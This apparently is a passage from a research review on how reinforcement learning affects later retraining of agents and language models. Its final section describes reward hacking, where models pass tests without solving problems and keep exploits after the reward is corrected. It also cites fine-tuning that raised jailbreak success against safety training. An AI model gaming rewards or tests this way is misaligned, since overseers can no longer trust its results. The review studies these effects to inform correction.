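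### Repeated reward swaps in Jelly Bean World

Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a designer can tune an agent's settings only on the beginning of its life. They trained DQN for 1.5 million steps in Anand and Precup's version of Jelly Bean World, changing only the reward, which they swapped every 150,000 steps (ten times, by the paper's count). They tuned the settings on only the first 300,000 steps, which included one period with each reward.

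Over ten seeds, the agent with these settings did better at first than one with default settings, but worse over the whole run. It may have recovered more slowly after each swap, but the researchers plotted only average reward over windows of 1,000 steps and did not report recovery times. A falling average could also mean that the agent reached a lower score each time, or that its behavior became unstable between swaps.

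In another of their experiments, DQN agents tuned on the first 1% of training also got worse later on, even though their pole-balancing task never changed. Tuning on short runs tended to select higher learning rates and less exploration, which help an agent learn quickly at first but can harm it later. In Jelly Bean World, this tuning led to a learning rate of 0.001 instead of the default 0.0001. A designer who tuned an agent only on short runs and then compared its checkpoints could therefore overestimate the effect of age.

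The remedies behaved differently in Jelly Bean World than in the Atari rotation. A penalty for moving away from the initial weights helped most, while the agent with CReLU started well and then collapsed after the third swap. Mesbahi and colleagues used CReLU only in the last layer, which may partly explain the difference. Some plasticity remedies helped, which is consistent with plasticity loss, but the penalty also weakens old preferences, so its success doesn't identify the cause.

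To find out whether recovery worsens, a designer should measure adaptation time after every swap and compare only swaps in the same direction, since red may be easier to learn than blue. A second agent should train for the same total time but undergo only the last swap. If both agents adapt to it equally slowly, total training time is more likely to be the cause than the number of swaps.

### Why longer training can help or hurt

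Training on the old reward can shorten later adaptation by teaching skills that remain useful, such as navigating a maze, but this benefit stops growing once the agent has mastered them. The time needed to undo old behavior can keep growing, at least in agents whose policies become ever more confident. These two effects suggest that adaptation time may first fall and then rise as prior training gets longer, although no published experiment has traced the whole curve.

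When the old behavior also earns most of the new reward, adaptation time should fall as the agent gains skill and then level off, as the results for picking and stacking suggest. When the rewards share some skills but call for conflicting behavior, adaptation time should fall at first and may then rise. The results for grasping and picking fit this pattern, with the fastest adaptation after 300 episodes of prior training. If little of the old skill is useful, adaptation time can start to rise almost immediately.

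A swap from blue to red belongs to the second case, because the agent can reuse its navigation but has to reverse its preference. For a policy gradient agent without a strong entropy bonus, longer training on blue should eventually make the swap slower. There is less reason to expect this slowdown in a DQN agent with an emptied buffer, a constant learning rate and a fixed exploration rate, because its value estimates stop growing more extreme once they are accurate. If the DQN agent's adaptation time kept rising long after its score on blue leveled off, the network would be the first thing to test.

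## Retraining language models after reinforcement learning

A language model has already learned many behaviors before reinforcement learning begins, because it was pretrained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Reinforcement learning then shifts its probabilities so that whole responses earn more reward. In the terms used for the maze agent, the prompt is the state and the response is the action.

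For language models, researchers use the base model, as it was before reinforcement learning, as the fresh agent, because a newly initialized model would write gibberish, earn no reward and learn nothing. The difference between the base model's run and the retrained model's run then shows how reinforcement learning affected the model's ability to learn, excluding the effects of pretraining. Reinforcement learning tends to change the model only to a limited extent, partly because many training recipes penalize divergence from the base model.

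A language model's new task usually differs from the old one in more than its reward. The maze agent sees the same mazes after a color swap, but a model that moves from math to fact-checking also gets new prompts. Persistence would mean treating the fact-checking prompts like math problems, so a designer has to look for the old behavior on the new prompts. Still being able to solve math problems doesn't count as persistence, because the two tasks don't conflict. The closest counterpart to a color swap is a developer correcting a flawed reward while keeping the prompts the same.

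### A second task after math or physics

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on two tasks in a row. Phase 1 was reinforcement learning on either math or physics questions. Phase 2 was 400 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard, where the model reads a claim and writes a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check it. Each step used 32 claims, with eight responses to each. For comparison, they also trained the base model on Phase 2 without Phase 1.

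After Phase 1 training on math, accuracy on HoVer-hard fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. The model trained on physics in Phase 1 reached 19.9%. In a separate run, a model trained only on HoVer-hard peaked at 19.7%, so physics training seems to have lowered final accuracy little or not at all.

Other models in the test went through Phase 1 with fast-slow training, the method the paper proposes. Every six steps of reinforcement learning, a second language model rewrites the prompts based on failed responses. The prompts then contain some of what the model needs for the task, and its weights change less. In Phase 2, these models got the same ordinary reinforcement learning as the others. The one trained on math came close to the run that started from the base model, and the one trained on physics reached 24.2% and was still improving.

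The math runs started from a different model, which Tiwari and colleagues had fine-tuned because the released Qwen3-8B was already near its ceiling in math. The fine-tuned model was worse at following instructions, which may help explain why training on math did so much more harm than training on physics. That difference does not explain why ordinary training did more harm than fast-slow training on the same math problems.

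The failure after math doesn't look like a network that can no longer change. Accuracy fell before it flattened out, so the early updates did alter the model's behavior. The training method suggests a reason why it never recovered. It scores each response against the others for the same claim:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all eight responses fail, they all get an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that claim. If the reward is all or nothing and every claim is equally hard, a model with success rate p fails all eight times with probability (1 − p)⁸. At the base model's accuracy of 2.6%, this happens for 81% of claims, which leaves about six useful claims per step. At 0.01%, the model would get one useful claim about every 39 steps. It would hardly improve even if its weights had lost no plasticity, like an agent with a saturated policy.

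Persistence could have lowered the success rate in the first place. The math prompt asks for the final answer in a box, while the HoVer-hard prompt asks for a query in a fenced code block. A model that kept boxing its answers might earn nothing on the new task. Tiwari and colleagues tracked only accuracy on the new task in Phase 2, which can't show whether this happened. Reading a few dozen responses from around step 40 could probably show whether the model was still boxing its answers.

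### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

In another experiment, the same researchers trained a model on three tasks in sequence, for 200 steps each, without resetting the optimizer. The tasks were an easier version of HoVer, then CodeIO (predicting a program's output), then physics. Ordinary reinforcement learning stalled on CodeIO, rising from 18.5% to a peak of only 21.1%. Starting from the base model, it had reached about 40% after 500 steps.

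They tried several variants of the three-task run:

| Training method | CodeIO accuracy at the end of the run |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| With 20% of each batch drawn from earlier tasks | 19.1% |
| With a penalty for diverging from the base model | 20.2% |
| With one automatically improved prompt per task | 34.2% |
| Fast-slow training | 40.6% |

All five kept a HoVer accuracy of 44–46%, so differences in forgetting can't explain the gaps. The improved prompt made by far the largest difference among the additions to ordinary training. This is evidence against the weights being badly damaged, since a new prompt changes what the model tries without repairing its weights.

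Two details weaken this argument. A better prompt alone raised the untrained base model's CodeIO accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%. The variant with improved prompts had also used one for HoVer, so its weights already differed from the stalled model's when CodeIO training began. A cleaner test would be to change only the stalled model's prompt and continue training.

The stall doesn't always occur either. When HoVer was trained last, after physics and CodeIO, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 49.0% on it and fast-slow training reached 45.6%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on six small puzzle tasks in sequence, for 100 steps each, learned every task with either method, although ordinary training leveled off at 80% on one task where fast-slow training reached 99.9%.

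In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) describe how reinforcement learning could make a later task harder without damaging the network. They trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 math problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose steadily, but after about 300 steps, the share of test problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below the base model's and kept falling.

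Nguyen and colleagues trace this to the model learning only from responses it happens to produce. Training reinforces solutions that were already likely, and those updates also make correct solutions to other problems less likely. As an invented example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.01%. Average accuracy rises from 26% to about 48%, but the chance of solving the second problem within 256 attempts drops from 99% to under 3%. If the next task depends on the kind of answer that has become rare, the model will start with almost nothing to learn from. They didn't switch tasks, so this explanation for the failure after math is plausible but untested.

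### Whether larger models keep their plasticity

Earlier experiments on images and games found that larger networks lose less plasticity, so language models might be large enough to avoid this loss. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested this with models of 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting vocabulary embeddings. The models learned to predict text in eight languages, one after another, with 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly the copy's error fell.

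Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh. The best fit for the number of languages a model can train on before the decline begins was

onset = 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.83

Doubling the number of parameters therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so the delay grows more slowly than the model. Extrapolated to a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 360 languages, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion parameters after about 9 trillion tokens. The three models that the researchers also trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages declined too, so abrupt changes of language weren't necessary for the decline.

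The changes were small. The largest model improved on its first Vietnamese score by just over 1.5% before it declined. The study compares each model with itself after one cycle, not with a newly initialized network, so an older model may still learn Vietnamese faster than a new one would.

None of the training used rewards, and it involved far more text than a typical reinforcement learning run. The 83-million-parameter model had seen about 280 billion tokens when it began to decline. The math runs by Tiwari and colleagues used 512 responses per step, each up to 8,192 tokens long, so 1,500 steps would total at most about 6 billion tokens. The gradual loss of plasticity that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured is therefore unlikely to have caused the failure after math training, unless reinforcement learning reduces plasticity much faster than training on ordinary text does.

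### Reward training that speeds up later learning

Earlier reward training can also help. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Marc-André Schulz used a design from animal experiments in which two subjects receive the same outcomes but only one controls them. The subjects were identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The task was a text game in which the model answers A or B twice.

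Both copies had already learned to answer B and then A. Over 64 further updates, one copy received a reward with 90% probability for that sequence and 10% for any other. The second, the yoked copy, received the same rewards as the first, regardless of its own answers. Both also received a small penalty for starting with B, and both rehearsed a second game. Schulz then reset the optimizer and trained each copy on a new version of the game with different answer tokens, once for each of the four possible sequences.

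The copies that had controlled their rewards learned faster in all eight pairs. Their expected reward after subtracting costs, averaged over the early and late measurements, rose 4.02 percentage points more than the yoked copies' did. Both groups ended up close to the maximum, so the difference was in speed. With four separately trained starting versions of the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the average advantage was 3.90 points.

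Most of the difference came from the benefit of control rather than damage from meaningless rewards. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than reference copies that only rehearsed the second game, while the yoked copies roughly matched the reference copies.

Control had also led the copies to practice different answers. A separate copy trained on the answers of a copy with control, but without its rewards, gained much of the same benefit. A second experiment removed this difference by giving both copies in each pair the same prewritten answers and the same number of rewards. One copy received rewards after one particular sequence, and the other after random sequences. On a new game with three options and three turns, the copies rewarded after one particular sequence gained 8.67 points more than the others and did better in all 16 pairs.

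The case closest to a reversed reward gave the weakest result. In this case, the new game rewarded A and then B, the opposite of the original rule. The advantage in a replication with eight new starting models was only 0.61 points, and the confidence interval included zero. All copies had practiced that sequence in the second game, which left less room for a difference. The experiment shows that reward training can speed up later learning, but does not clearly show that it speeds up learning the opposite of what the model was rewarded for.

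Schulz also separated a copy's behavior from its ability to learn. He approximated each copy by its starting answers and a matrix describing how small changes to its weights would shift those answers. A simulation using both parts predicted the copies' actual advantage well. When the simulation gave both copies in a pair the same matrix but kept their different starting answers, almost all of the predicted advantage disappeared. Swapping the matrices reversed the advantage. The advantage therefore came from how the copies responded to training, which a test of their answers wouldn't have revealed.

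The same approach could help determine whether a retrained model learns slowly because of its policy or its network. But the approximation was accurate mainly over the first eight updates, in a game with four possible outcomes. The earlier reward training was also very short, so the results don't show what thousands of steps would do.

### More training, then a faster return

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that models with more training toward one behavior were easier to retrain toward the opposite behavior, contrary to what would happen if training simply locked behavior in. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, using 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples, then trained each version on 100 to 2,000 negative examples. They ran a parallel experiment with safe and unsafe answers to questions.

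Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first. When they were then trained on negative examples, their scores fell faster and ended up lower than those of models trained on fewer positive examples. The drop was steep at first and then leveled off. It was also steeper in larger models (the sizes compared were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining.

Ji and colleagues call a model's tendency to return toward its pretrained behavior elasticity. They compare the datasets a model has trained on to springs, with larger datasets as stiffer springs. Further training weakens the effect of the small fine-tuning dataset far more than that of the enormous pretraining dataset. They prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions about the data. The analogy explains why fine-tuning is fragile, but it's less clear why the effect of 10,000 fine-tuning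 examples should fade faster than that of 1,000, since the larger dataset should be the stiffer spring. They argue that models fine-tuned on more examples return faster because they had moved further from their pretrained behavior.

Transferable skills, such as the maze agent's ability to get around walls, could also contribute. A model that has learned from 10,000 positive reviews has had a lot of practice writing reviews, so it may need only a few negative ones to change its tone.

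Another of their experiments compares training forward, from an earlier checkpoint toward the responses of a later one, with training backward. Training backward gave a lower error for every model and dataset. For example, the error for Llama2-7B on a set of general instructions was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. This is weaker evidence, because the two errors are measured on different texts, and one set may be easier to predict.

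Later work supports the idea that models drift back toward pretraining. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by how large an update each would cause. For Qwen-2.5-7B, training on large-update examples raised the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on medium-update examples raised it to 5.8%. The model trained on large-update examples was also closer to the pretrained model and further from the safety-trained one. But Bach and colleagues didn't vary the amount of safety training, so they didn't retest whether more of it leads to a faster return toward the pretrained model.

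These experiments all used supervised training, where each example shows the model the desired response. The model therefore avoids the main obstacle for a confident policy, which is discovering the new behavior by trying it. The reverse training also moved the model back toward something it could do before. A corrected reward may require behavior that is new to the model, and the elasticity results don't cover that case. They do show that longer training doesn't always make behavior harder to reverse.

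### Correcting a reward that a model has learned to exploit

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If the designer corrects the reward and continues training on the same prompts, only the reward changes. How often the model still uses the old exploit would measure persistence, and how often it solves the problem honestly would measure how well it has learned the new task. Direct measurements of both rates during further reinforcement learning are hard to find, but some related experiments give numbers or a method.

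*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) corrected the reward by retraining the reward model, a network trained to score responses, on examples of exploits that an earlier policy had found. Reward hacking still occurred, and the reward model's scores kept rising while scores on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. Most of the exploits were different from the earlier ones.

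The paper mentions restarting policy training as one of the drawbacks of this approach, which suggests that the second policy didn't start with the first one's learned behavior. If so, the experiment shows that a corrected reward can have new flaws, but it doesn't show a model abandoning its old exploits and finding new ones, or how long an old exploit survives.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) measured reward hacking learned through supervised training rather than reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-14B was trained on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking and an equal number of ordinary examples. On 150 new tasks that could be gamed, it scored 63.5 on a hacking scale from 0 to 100, compared with 20.9 for the base model. Deleting 151 of the demonstrations from the training data changed the score by only 0.2 points. Removing some of the demonstrations therefore did not prevent the habit, but this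 result does not show whether training with a corrected reward would make the model unlearn it.

*IR³* (2026) proposes a procedure closer to the one needed. It estimates which part of the reward encourages hacking, removes that part, and continues reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the model as it was before the correction. The penalty is meant to protect the model's other abilities, but it can also protect the exploit. For two possible responses, the best policy under such a penalty satisfies

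log-odds of exploit = old log-odds + (reward for exploit − reward for honest solution) / β

where β is the strength of the penalty. It has the same form as the formula for the agent that forms habits. Suppose the model used the exploit 99% of the time, and the corrected reward gives 0 for the exploit and 1 for an honest solution. With β = 0.1, the best policy uses the exploit less than 1% of the time. With β = 0.5, it still uses it 93% of the time, however long training continues. A designer who sees an exploit survive should therefore check the penalty before blaming the network, for instance by measuring divergence from the original base model instead of the one that learned to hack.
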